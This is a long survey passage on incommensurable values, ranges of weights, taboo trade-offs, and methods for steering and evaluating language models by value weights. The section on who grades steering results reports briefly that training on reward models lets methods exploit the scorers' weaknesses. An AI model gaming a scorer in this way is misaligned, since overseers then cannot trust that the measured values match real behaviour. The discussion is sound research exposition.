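The best-known argument that some options have no ranking uses another of Raz's examples, a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Chang calls it the small-improvement argument:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
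2. A slightly improved legal career is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. So the two original careers aren't equally good either, and none of the three usual relations holds between them.

If two careers were equally good, a small pay rise in one would settle the choice between them, because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. Many people facing such a choice find that a small pay rise doesn't settle it. If they are right, the two careers were not equally good.

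One reply is that people are only uncertain. Perhaps one career really is better and they know too little to tell. If so, the first or third premise is false. This is plausible for careers, since nobody knows how either will turn out. It is less plausible for a driver who knows exactly how long two routes take and how much fuel each uses, though the driver may still be unsure how much the fuel matters.

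John Broome and others attribute such cases to vagueness instead. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the matter. Similarly, it may be indeterminate which career is better. Broome also argues that vagueness and incommensurability can't both exist, but critics have found many counterexamples to a principle his argument depends on.

A program that treats a refusal to trade values as uncertainty needs a different design from one that assumes no ranking exists. Suppose a driver has an exact weight on efficiency, somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8, but doesn't know what it is. If every weight in that range is equally likely, the program can use 0.7 to produce a single ranking of routes, because a route's expected total equals its total at the average weight. This method doesn't apply if the driver has no exact weight.

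In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo.

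The weak point in Chang's argument is its assumption about small differences. Similar reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that nobody ever goes bald by losing one hair at a time. Even if the argument fails, Chang has identified a real difference between "these can't be compared" and "these are close in a way that isn't equality".

### A range of weights

A formal way to allow for unranked options is to replace the single list of weights with a set of lists, W. Option e is then at least as good as option f exactly when

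w₁s₁(e) + … + wₘsₘ(e) ≥ w₁s₁(f) + … + wₘsₘ(f) for every list (w₁, …, wₘ) in W.

If e wins under some lists and f under others, neither is better.

Suppose the driver's weight on efficiency ranges from 0.6 to 0.8. The table shows the totals for the two familiar routes and for a city route that is half a minute faster, so its efficiency score is −1.75 instead of −1.8.

| Weight on efficiency | City route | Faster city route | Highway |
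|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1.880 | −1.850 | −1.740 |
| 0.7 | −1.860 | −1.825 | −1.830 |
| 0.8 | −1.840 | −1.800 | −1.920 |

The highway scores higher than the city route at a weight of 0.6 and lower at 0.8, so neither is better. The faster city route scores higher than the original at every weight, but still lower than the highway at 0.6. The range therefore reproduces all three premises of the small-improvement argument. A program that used only the midpoint, 0.7, would report a slight preference for the highway, which a half-minute change in travel time would reverse.

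If fuel use stays the same, the city route is better at every weight in the range if it takes less than about 15 minutes and 40 seconds, and worse at every weight if it takes more than 19 minutes. A program only has to check the two ends of the range, because the difference between two totals changes linearly with the weight.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, prove the theorem behind this idea. Suppose a person's preferences between gambles are transitive, though not necessarily complete, and satisfy two standard conditions. Independence means that mixing the same third gamble into both options doesn't reverse a preference, and continuity rules out sudden jumps. Then there is a set of utility functions such that the person likes one gamble at least as much as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every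 function in the set. This set is unique in a well-defined sense, much as the single utility function is in the classic theorem. The theorem also requires the outcomes to form a compact space, which any finite list does.

This yields a set of utility functions, but not yet a set of weights. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014) derive the weights in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, which extends Harsanyi's result to incomplete rankings. If each value on its own ranks every pair of gambles, and the overall ranking agrees whenever all the values do, the possible weights are non-negative and form a convex set, so any mixture of two lists of weights in the set is also in it. With two values and weights that add up to 1, the set is a range of possible weights for either value.

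### What a range adds for the reader

The driver's efficiency score is in tens of minutes, so a single weight of 0.7 implies that the driver would spend about 4.3 minutes to save a litre of fuel. A range from 0.6 to 0.8 implies that the driver would certainly spend up to 2.5 minutes per litre, would certainly not spend more than 6.7, and has no settled preference in between. The highway takes three more minutes and saves 0.8 litres, which is 3.75 minutes per litre, so the driver has no settled preference about taking it.

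A single number doesn't show which options the driver left unranked, even when it never contradicts the driver's preferences. An early version of Dubra and colleagues' paper, circulated as Manolo (2002), proves that one utility function can always respect all of a person's definite preferences. But nobody can recover those preferences from the function, because it also ranks the pairs the person left open. A reader who sees a weight of 0.7 can't tell whether the driver firmly prefers the highway or an analyst picked the figure from the middle of a range.

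Researchers can't find the range from forced choices alone, because someone with exact weights and some randomness in their choices would also switch between close options, as many people in the kidney studies did. Researchers would have to let people answer "I can't say", or ask them for the largest sacrifice they would surely make and the smallest they would surely refuse.

A range of weights leaves some choices undecided, and a wider range leaves more. At its widest, W contains every possible list of weights, and one option is better than another only if it is at least as good on every value, which rarely happens when there are many values.

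### Acting on an undecided choice

A navigation app has to suggest a route even when the driver's range of weights doesn't settle which is better. Under Amartya Sen's rule of maximisation, an option is acceptable as long as no available option is better, so the app can suggest either route. Chang is stricter, and thinks a choice between two options can be objectively rational if they are on a par but not if they are incomparable. The range doesn't show which case applies, because in both cases neither route is better across the whole range.

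Allowing either option can lead to a worse result over several choices. Suppose the app has suggested the faster city route, then switches to the highway, and then switches to the original city route. Each switch is permissible because neither option is better, but the driver ends up with a route that is half a minute slower than the first and has no advantage over it. Broome answers that someone who chooses a legal career over a musical one has also rejected any worse musical career, and should stick to that rejection unless they disown the earlier choice. A program can follow this rule if it keeps a record of the options it has already turned down.

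A range can also settle a gamble when it can't settle any of the outcomes. Let a coin decide between two plans:

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | City route, half a minute faster | Highway, half a minute faster |
| B | Highway | City route |

Whichever way the coin lands, the driver can't say that plan A turned out better. But plan A has a higher average total at every weight, because it offers the same even chance of each road as plan B and saves half a minute on both. The philosopher Caspar Hare, who devised the puzzle in another form, also recommends the improved plan.

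### Taboo trade-offs

Ranges of weights describe people who can't decide, but not people who think the exchange itself is wrong. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied reactions to such exchanges in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. They define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods.

Their first experiment recruited 127 students from campus political groups and asked them to judge exchanges of money for various things. Some were routine, such as buying a house or paying a doctor. Others were illegal or controversial, such as buying votes, body organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale of moral outrage, the routine exchanges averaged 2.68 and the illegal or controversial ones 4.48. Libertarians expressed little outrage at either kind, which suggests that which exchanges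 people consider taboo depends on their community.

In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. In one version, Robert could pay $1 million for a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or spend the money on equipment and salaries. In the other, two boys needed the only available liver. Some participants read that Robert decided quickly, and others read that he thought about it for a long time.

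| Robert's decision | Outrage if quick | Outrage if slow |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny instead of spending the money on the hospital | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Spent the money on the hospital instead of saving Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Chose one of the two boys (average of both choices) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Tetlock and colleagues found that people thought better of a man for deliberating over which of two children to save, but worse of him for deliberating over whether to save a child or money, even if he chose the child. They explain this with Raz's idea that merely comparing certain things betrays one of them.

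This result is a problem for anyone who wants to publish weights. If a hospital's allocation system has published weights for both lives saved and money spent, anyone can calculate the price they imply for a life. Some people will object to having any price at all, as well as to its size. Hiding the trade-off might upset fewer people, but that is a poor reason to hide it. However, the participants were judging a fictional administrator and may react differently to software.

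### Do the refusals hold?

Psychologists also use "protected values" to mean values that people say they would never trade off. In a weighted sum, such a refusal amounts to an infinite trade-off rate, or a strict priority. Baron and Spranca's *Protected Values* (1997) argues that these values are absolute rules about actions, not judgements about how good the outcomes are. In five experiments, people who resisted trade-offs also tended to ignore the quantity at stake, to see the rule as a moral obligation on themselves, and to deny that a trade-off was necessary.

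People with a protected value for forests think they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase wouldn't affect any forest. A score for the area of forest left standing can't capture this, so a description of their values would need a separate score for whether the person takes part in the destruction.

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested whether people stand by their refusals. They asked 50 students about 13 situations, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or electing a politician who had made racist comments. In 57% of their answers, the students said the situation was unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. When the interviewer asked them to imagine benefits that would justify it, the students could do so for about half of these refusals but withdrew only about 10% of them.

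A later experiment with 63 people found a stronger effect. Among participants who had to look for counterexamples to half of the items, refusals fell from 48% to 34% on those items and barely changed on the others (46% before, 47% after). People had apparently not considered exceptions until someone asked them to.

People also dropped their refusals when the harm was unlikely. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that offered benefits such as cheaper food or less child malnutrition, but might cause allergic deaths, extinctions or other harm. The table shows how often they approved the wheat when the benefit was certain. It separates cases where the person stated a rule (that the wheat was acceptable only if harmless, or not even then) from cases where they didn't.

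| Chance of harm | Approved despite an absolute rule | Approved with no such rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

If avoiding harm had infinite weight, no benefit could make up for even the smallest chance of it. Some people may treat a chance of one in ten million as zero. But in another experiment, people with protected values also accepted harm more readily when there was less of it, which rounding small chances to zero doesn't explain.

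Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held" and suggest measuring trade-offs where the stakes are small, then extrapolating to larger ones. The extrapolation is risky because the percentages are averages over people, so they could come from individuals who each ignore a risk below some cut-off and refuse outright above it. For such people, a trade-off rate measured on tiny risks would be wrong for large ones. Baron and Leshner leave open whether people would accept the extrapolation.

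Other studies disagree about how rigid these values are. Tetlock (2003) reports that people often accept taboo trade-offs that are redescribed as routine, or as tragic choices between two sacred values. In Tanner and Medin's experiment on environmental decisions, *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, the wording of outcomes clearly affected people with few protected values but had no effect on people with strong ones. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* compared two ways of measuring preferences and found that the method affects whether people with protected values ignore quantities.

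Someone who backs down from a refusal under questioning may have overstated it at first, or the questioning may have worn them down. Since most people in the interviews who refused a trade kept refusing when questioned, a developer shouldn't assume that everyone who refuses would accept the trade for a large enough gain. It is safer to record the refusal, ask about a few extreme cases, and add any exceptions the person accepts to the rule.

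### What weights leave out

Some researchers think the problem is more fundamental than people refusing to make trades. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of human values, and that utility functions neglect the possibility that those values may be incommensurable. In philosophy, a thick concept both describes and evaluates. Calling an act "cruel", for example, tells us more about it than calling it "bad".

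In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) develop the objection in three parts. Preferences mix values with everything else that affects choices, such as addiction or social pressure. Someone may put career before family out of ambition or out of fear of their parents' disapproval, and the preference looks the same either way. Preferences also leave out reasons, such as valuing honesty because it makes trust possible. Finally, they leave out social meaning. For example, applause expresses appreciation only where people share that convention.

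Named weights avoid some of this, because they at least identify which value favoured an option, and grounding each value in people's separate judgements about it can keep some of their other motives out of its meaning. But the weights still leave out people's reasons. Two drivers might both spend five minutes to save a litre of fuel, one to reduce carbon emissions and the other to save money. Their weights and choices are identical. If both switch to an expensive carbon-free fuel, the first driver no longer has a reason to save it and the second has a stronger one. A program given only their weights would have no basis for treating them differently.

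Reasons also matter when people disagree. Suppose one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks it below. Edelman and colleagues point out that a preference model records this as a difference in taste, although each group has arguments that might persuade the other. They don't think writing values down as plain text solves the problem. A chatbot instructed to "be helpful" might respond to a student's take-home exam by giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts, and the instruction doesn't specify which is helpful.

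### What would replace them

Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without prescribing which values people should hold. They describe four kinds of restriction:

- A model can limit values by topic or format, for example by admitting only criteria that are part of living well. This excludes getting rich, which is a means to other things.
- It can require a connection to practice, so that a rule counts as a norm only if a community actually accepts it.
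- It can test whether a value serves some basic function, as honesty does by remaining useful across many situations and points of view.
- It can require that a new value improve on an old one, for instance by correcting an omission. Someone torn between honesty and tact might arrive at respect for the listener, which explains when each should come first.

The most concrete example is the interviews used to build the moral graph. A language model asks participants how ChatGPT should respond to a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It then helps them identify what they would consider when choosing a reply. This replaces slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice" with criteria such as whether the reply is kind or supportive.

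Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want AI systems to meet standards that suit their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and they want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate those standards. On this view, the weight one user puts on honesty counts but doesn't settle how honest the system should be, much as one patient's opinion doesn't settle how honest doctors should be.

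These proposals are much less developed than weighted sums. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Neither thick models nor the moral graph specifies how much of one value to give up for another when, for example, a kinder reply would be less honest.

### Does every system that acts reveal a trade-off?

Defenders of weights can argue that choices trade values against each other even when nobody writes down a rate. Sending a driver along the highway trades three extra minutes for a saving of 0.8 litres of fuel. A hospital that buys equipment instead of paying for a transplant also makes a trade. Economists add that scarcity makes such trades unavoidable. If a system will make them anyway, it seems better to state the rate so that people can see it and object to it.

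This is a good argument that a system makes trade-offs, but a weaker one that weights describe how it decides. One choice shows only that the app's trade-off rate, if it has one, is at least 3.75 minutes per litre. A series of choices may fit no single rate, as with the person whose choices among three routes formed a circle, or a program that follows minimum standards. A system can act in every situation without having the consistent preferences that a weighted sum requires.

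The system's choice also may not reflect the values of the person it serves. When the driver's range of weights leaves two routes undecided and the app picks the highway by default, that choice reflects how the app breaks ties. If the app later infers from its own log that this driver prefers the highway, it will be treating its default as the driver's value. Its designers can prevent this by recording which choices were determined by the driver's weights and which by the app's default.

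## When a weight is changed, does behaviour change as its label says?

People who disagree with an adjustable system's weights can change them. A driver who thinks a navigation app gives fuel too much weight can lower that weight and get different routes without retraining the program, and the next driver can set different weights. Language models are usually less flexible. According to *One Model for All* (2026), the standard training method commits a model to a single average preference that the developer chose. The paper calls a model controllable if its behaviour varies systematically with the preferences users state.

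Training a separate model for each set of weights can serve many value systems, but the number of models rises quickly. Three values with weights in steps of 0.1 already require 66 models. Researchers have found several methods that need less training. These methods apply the weights to different things, so the same weight can mean different things in different methods.

### A policy that takes the weights as input

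A weight-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, w), chooses its action a from the list of weights w as well as the current state s. During training, the program draws many different sets of weights and looks for the policy that makes

w₁G₁(w) + … + wₘGₘ(w)

as large as possible on average. Here Gᵢ(w) is the total reward on value i that the policy collects when it receives the weights w.

Mu and colleagues do this with a form of Q-learning. For every state, action and set of weights, the program keeps a list Q(s, a, w) of the totals it expects on each value. When action a in state s leads to a new state s′, the program moves its estimate towards

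r(s, a) + γQ(s′, a′, w′),

where r(s, a) lists the rewards just received and γ discounts later ones. The program chooses a′ and w′ to give the largest total under the original weights w. Suppose an agent with equal weights expects scores of (5, 3) from its usual way of continuing, a weighted total of 4. If it has learned a continuation for weights of 0.7 and 0.3 that scores (6, 4), a total of 5, the update uses that one. What the agent learns for one value system therefore helps it serve others.

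With this method the weights keep their usual meaning, because the program judges the policy by the weighted sum for whatever weights it receives.

### Averaging the parameters of several models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one copy of a model for each objective and then average the copies' parameters, which are the numbers inside the network. (Machine-learning researchers usually call these "weights" too.) If θᵢ is the list of parameters of the copy trained on objective i, the averaged model has the parameters

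θ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λₘθₘ,

where the λs are non-negative and add up to 1. A new user needs only new λs.

It isn't obvious that this should work, since a network's behaviour is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues hypothesise that the averaged model scores at least as well on every reward as the copies do on average:

Rₖ(λ₁θ₁ + … + λₘθₘ) ≥ λ₁Rₖ(θ₁) + … + λₘRₖ(θₘ).

They tested this on the language model LLaMA-7B by training one copy to write complete news summaries and another to write factual ones. The averaged models did better than the inequality requires, and came close to the results of separate training runs for many sets of weights. The method works only if all the copies start from the same pretrained model and stay near it. It fails for networks trained from scratch.

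Each λ is a model's share in the average, not a weight on a value, so the formula doesn't guarantee that λ = 0.7 produces the best model for someone who puts a weight of 0.7 on the corresponding value. Rame and colleagues suggest either using the person's weights as the λs or trying several averages on sample tasks and keeping the one that scores best.

Averaging can also go wrong because the changes that teach a model one value may undo those that teach it another. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, try to prevent this. They write the model as

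θ = θ₀ + ω₁d₁ + … + ωₘdₘ,

where θ₀ is the original model and dᵢ is the change that training on value i makes to its parameters. They learn the changes one at a time, minimising

(error on the preference data for value i) + α × (statistical dependence between dᵢ and the earlier changes).

They also let each ω vary independently from 0 to 1, so the combined model can use every change at full strength. They then score many combinations and keep those on the Pareto front. The table shows reward-model scores for LLaMA2-7B with and without the two additions.

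| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Neither addition | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Independent ωs only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Dependence penalty only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both | 1.66 | 0.61 |

Reducing the interference helps. These results show that the method finds good combinations, but not that each ω controls its value. The ωs are also hard to read as priorities, because settings of (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) give the two values the same relative importance but produce different models.

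### Weights in the loss or in the prompt

Developers can instead put the weights into the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + … + wₘLₘ(θ),

where Lᵢ measures how badly the model fits the preference data for value i. This is simple, but it fixes the weights during training, so new weights require a new run.

Writing the weights into the prompt avoids this. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, begin each prompt with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". In training, they reward each answer with the weighted sum of its scores, using the same weights as the prompt, so the model can learn how the percentages should affect its answers. Without such training, a model has to infer this from the prompt alone. When *MATO* (2026) compared methods by moving the weight between helpfulness and humour from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2,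 prompting alone gave good answers but poorly spread trade-offs.

The training weights also matter. When Lee and colleagues drew them mostly from near the middle of the range, the model handled the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness well, but its range of trade-offs between humour and helpfulness collapsed. Drawing more extreme weights restored that range. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore keeps shifting the training towards the weights for which the model currently receives the least reward. It took about nine hours on one graphics processor, a tenth of the computing needed to train a separate model for each set of weights.

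### Why the response is uneven

As with the driver's two routes, behaviour can jump even after perfect training. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10) on two objectives. The middle policy is best when the weight on the first objective is between 0.4 and 0.6, so someone who raises that weight from 0.41 to 0.59 sees no change and may conclude that the control is broken. Just above 0.6, the first policy becomes best and the scores jump to (10, 0).

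Language models usually respond less abruptly to a change in weights, because developers penalise them during training for departing too far from their original behaviour. Under such a penalty, the best policy still gives lower-scoring answers some probability. Suppose that a model originally gives three answers equally often, and that these answers have the same scores as the three policies. With a penalty of a certain strength, the probability of each answer becomes proportional to e raised to its weighted total. The table compares the resulting average scores with those of a system that always picks the best answer.

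| Weight on the first value | Always picks the best | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (6, 6) | (5.6, 5.6) |
| 0.6 | (6, 6) or (10, 0) | (7.5, 3.4) |
| 0.7 | (10, 0) | (8.8, 1.7) |
| 0.8 | (10, 0) | (9.5, 0.7) |
| 0.9 | (10, 0) | (9.8, 0.3) |

The jump is gone, but the scores still change unevenly. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 moves them about five times as far as going from 0.8 to 0.9.

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, compare the weight to a dial that moves a point along the Pareto front at varying speed. If f(w) is the list of scores that the best policy achieves at weight w, the speed is the length of its derivative:

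v(w) = ‖df/dw‖.

Φ(w) is the fraction of the front covered as the weight goes from 0 to w. It equals the speed added up over that range, divided by the length of the whole front. To get evenly spaced policies, the program picks the weights at which Φ(w) is 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. It estimates Φ as it goes, by solving the problem for a few weights and measuring the gaps between the results.

A developer could use this to build a slider on which equal movements produce equal changes in the scores. The slider would be pleasant to use, but a setting of 0.7 would no longer correspond to a weight of 0.7, so nobody could work out a trade-off rate from it directly. Changing the units of the scores would also move the halfway point, because the length of the front depends on those units.

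### When one weight moves several outcomes

Changing one weight often affects other values as well. Suppose a car can follow two plans, which score (5, 4, 8) and (8, 7, 3) on safety, comfort and achievement. With weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, it follows the first plan. If its owner raises the weight on safety to 0.5 and shrinks the others in proportion, the car switches to the second. Comfort improves by three points, as much as safety does, although its weight has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.14.

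This is a fault only if the system could have changed just what its owner asked for, which the car can't do if every safer plan is also more comfortable. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a task where separate changes are possible in principle. They asked models to rewrite texts, for example to make them harder to read or less formal, and used fixed formulas to score reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each from 0 to 1.

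They split the error into miscalibration and side effects. Suppose a user wants a text to be 0.4 harder to read and no more formal, and the model makes it 0.3 harder and 0.3 more formal. The miscalibration is the shortfall in difficulty divided by the requested change, 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The side effect is the unrequested change divided by the total change, 0.3/√(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.71.

Across 2,048 requests to models including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, the lowest median side effect, a measure of unrequested changes to the text, was 0.718. Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount but hardly better at leaving everything else alone. When asked for harder text, Llama 3.3 also made it more formal. Its total error was 0.404 when users wanted difficulty and formality to move in the same direction and 0.535 when they wanted opposite directions. Telling a smaller Llama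 model not to change anything else didn't solve the problem.

Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train that smaller model on difficulty and formality alone. Its average total error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but its side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The original model had kept its side effects down partly by copying 13% of the texts unchanged. After training, side effects were about equally large whether the two changes went together or in opposite directions, mostly because they had grown from 0.216 to 0.322 on the requests that used to be easier.

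### Steering language models by named values

Difficulty and formality are easy to measure, but they aren't values. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on 32 values, duties and rights. They requested each one at an intensity of −2 (strongly rejects), −1, +1 or +2 (strongly values). For +2, for instance, they told a model that it was a person who strongly values the welfare of the people close to them. They then asked it one of 500 questions, such as whether to give money to charity or spend it on a luxury. They scored each answer from −10 to 10 and compared it with the model's normal answer.

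An intensity sets how strongly an answer should express a value, not how much of another value to give up for it, so it isn't a weight. But users of either face the question of whether changing the number has the effect its label suggests.

How much behaviour changed depended heavily on the model. Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved furthest. GPT-4.1 and Mistral 3.1 moved moderately in both directions, while Qwen3 and gpt-oss responded to positive requests but only weakly to negative ones. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 barely moved on values such as benevolence, even at −2. In one example, Claude declined to play someone who rejects the well-being of people close to them. Its developers may well want that limit, but a user adjusting the weight with a slider would need to know that the slider stops working there.

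The response also depended on the value. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. Hedonism and most rights could be raised but were hard to lower. Security moved mostly downward, because the models' normal answers already supported it strongly.

Models had more trouble with targets for several values at once. When two similar values had targets of 2 and 1, the answers shifted in about the right ratio. With opposed values, models tended to follow one target at the expense of the other. Kim and colleagues also gave models five targets at once (one +2, two +1, one −1 and one −2), and the value with +2 largely determined the result. When universalism's target was +2 and benevolence's was −2, benevolence fell only to about neutral. With universalism at +2, conformity could fall even when its own target was positive. One value may legitimately dominate a choice in a weighted sum, but these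 prompts set a level for each value, and the models didn't match those levels.

The effects also wore off. Kim and colleagues set the target for benevolence once, at the start of a 100-question conversation, and repeated this 50 times for each setting with Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The answers gradually drifted back towards neutral, slightly faster after a negative target. *Model vs. User* (2026) also reports that steering effects often fade or reverse during a conversation, although some methods kept their direction under opposing pressure. No human took part in the conversations in either study.

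In one experiment, Kim and colleagues compared models' predictions with real people's answers. They built value profiles for 22 demographic groups from 5% of a set of opinion-survey data, gave a model each profile, and asked it to predict the group's most common answers. Compared with only naming the group, profiles based on Schwartz's values raised average accuracy from 56.5% to 58.6% for Qwen3, from 53.2% to 57.8% for Phi-4, and from 57.5% to 58.2% for GLM-4. These gains are modest, and some of them may come from information in the profile about the group's other answers rather than from the models' understanding of values.

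### Values nobody asked to change

Some methods steer a model by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) used seven such methods to steer models towards each of 20 values. It measured the effect on the other 19 by how often the model picked the answer that fitted a value over a neutral one.

Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. If a model represents values as people do, steering it towards one value should strengthen neighbouring values and weaken opposing ones. Steering had this effect when the change to the model's activations was calculated by comparing its activations on contrasting answers. Methods that search directly for a change that produces the right answers did about as well on the target value, but their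 effects on other values were much less predictable.

Predictable side effects are easier to accept, but users still didn't ask for them. The circle describes which values tend to go together across many people, but some people combine values that usually conflict. A method that follows the circle closely may serve those people badly, much as Llama 3.3 did poorly at making texts harder to read but less formal.

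Prompting does comparatively well on side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined eleven measures of side effects on two Gemma 2 models, weighting the measures in a million different ways. When the weights were fairly even, hardly any other method beat prompting on both the intended effect and the side effects. This result was less robust when a few measures had nearly all the weight.

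### Who decides whether it worked?

Most of these results depend on a program that scores the answers. If the same scorer defines the value and grades the outcome, a good result shows that the system can control the score, which may not match what people mean by the value. For example, uHelp's formula for fairness rewards members who ask for more help than they offer, the opposite of what the single mothers wanted. An app that maximised this score would pass any test based on the formula, but raising its weight on fairness would make it less fair in the mothers' eyes.

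Training makes the problem worse, because it rewards a model for finding whatever raises the score. *MATO* reports that methods which train on reward models are more prone to exploit those models' weaknesses without producing meaningful answers. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) involves no such training, but it also relies on an automatic scorer, comparing prompts with a classifier that decides whether a sentence supports one of Schwartz's values. Sentences that oppose a value and sentences that don't mention it both count as lacking the value, so the score can't distinguish a cruel answer from a neutral one.

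Language models also disagree when they grade texts for values. Kim and colleagues asked several models to rate how strongly texts supported or opposed a value. For 48% of the texts, some models gave a positive rating and others a negative one. Having the models rank texts against each other reduced this to 29%, so the main experiments rank each answer against texts that already have scores. The default judge, Gemma 3, helped score these reference texts. It was also among the models that responded most strongly to steering, so its own results may partly reflect agreement with itself. Changing the judge affected the scores of unsteered answers only modestly.

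*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) argues that researchers should first establish whether a model can recognise a value in ordinary language. It offers a test set of 1,000 Russian texts, each labelled by two people.

Few of the steering studies asked people to judge the results:

| Study | What graded the behaviour | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Rame and colleagues (language tasks) | The reward models used in training | Preference data for the reward models |
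| Xu and colleagues | Separate reward models and GPT-4 | Preference data for training |
| Chang and colleagues | Fixed formulas | A check of answers flagged as invalid |
| Kim and colleagues | Gemma 3, with scored reference texts | 25 people rated and ranked sample texts |

Kim and colleagues' 25 evaluators agreed with the scorer 85.3% of the time about which of two texts better expressed a value, and their ratings differed from its scores by an average of 1.4 points on the 20-point scale. This is good evidence that the scorer measures something people recognise. But the evaluation used sample texts, and the scorer may make errors on a steered model's answers that it doesn't make on those texts.

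A more direct test would show people two answers to the same question, one produced with a low weight on safety and one with a high weight, and ask which is safer without revealing the weights. They could also say whether the answers differ in any other way. If they can't pick out the safer answer, the weight's label is misleading, even if the scores change as expected. Researchers would need to choose judges from the community whose definition of the value the system uses.

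## Can people read, check and correct a weighted model of values?

Blind comparisons of a system's answers could show whether a weight's label fits the behaviour, but not which weight produced a particular decision or whether seeing the weights helps people understand the system. Researchers have studied the last two questions, though language models have judged the results more often than people have.

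### Weight and contribution

As the two routes showed, a weight's effect on a decision also depends on how far the options differ on that value. When a program compares option e with option f, value i contributes

wᵢ × (sᵢ(e) − sᵢ(f))

to the difference between their totals. A positive contribution favours e and a negative one favours f. The contributions add up to the whole difference, so together they account for the decision completely.

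Suppose a reward model has one component that specialises in cooking questions, another that gives higher scores to answers with sources, and a gating network that sets their weights based on the prompt. When someone asks how long to rest chopped garlic, the gating network puts most of the weight on the cooking component.

| Component | Weight | Score of answer 1 | Score of answer 2 | Contribution |
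|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.8 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sources | 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.6 |

The cooking component gives both answers the same score, so answer 1's entire lead comes from the other component. Someone who looked only at the weights would wrongly conclude that the cooking component decided the result. Score differences alone can also mislead, since a component with a difference of 10 and a weight of 0.01 contributes only 0.1.

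Contributions also solve part of the problem with units. For the driver with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, efficiency contributes 0.20 in favour of the city route and sustainability contributes 0.27 in favour of the highway. Measuring time in minutes changes the weights to 1/6 and 5/6 and the contributions to 0.50 and 0.67. This reverses the order of the weights, but the contributions stay in the ratio of three to four.

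However, a contribution explains only one comparison. The highway beats the 30-minute route on time alone, because both use 1.2 litres of fuel. A system could publish its weights once, but it would have to report contributions for each decision.

### Naming components by what they contribute

In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) use contributions to interpret reward models whose components start unnamed. Each model has 20 components and learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred. After training, a language model reads some examples for each component and describes what they have in common.

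The description of a component depends on which examples the researchers choose. The prompts on which the component has its largest weights show where the model uses it, but not how it scores answers. A typical description is that the prompts are requests for baking advice. Wang and colleagues instead choose the ten pairs of answers to which the component contributes most, whichever answer it scores higher. This produces descriptions such as "Blunt, sardonic humor rather than polite, measured replies".

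To test whether the chosen examples are representative, they measured how often a component and the whole model scored the same answer higher. They also removed the component and counted how many of the model's decisions changed. The table shows the results for answers from Reddit.

| Models compared | Examples chosen by | Component agrees with model | Decisions changed by removal |
|---|---|---|---|
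| Two models, trained differently | Weight | 61.6% | 2.2% |
| | Contribution | 92.9% | 7.2% |
| The same model throughout | Weight | 77.9% | 8.3% |
| | Score difference | 85.6% | 7.5% |
| | Contribution | 93.4% | 7.9% |

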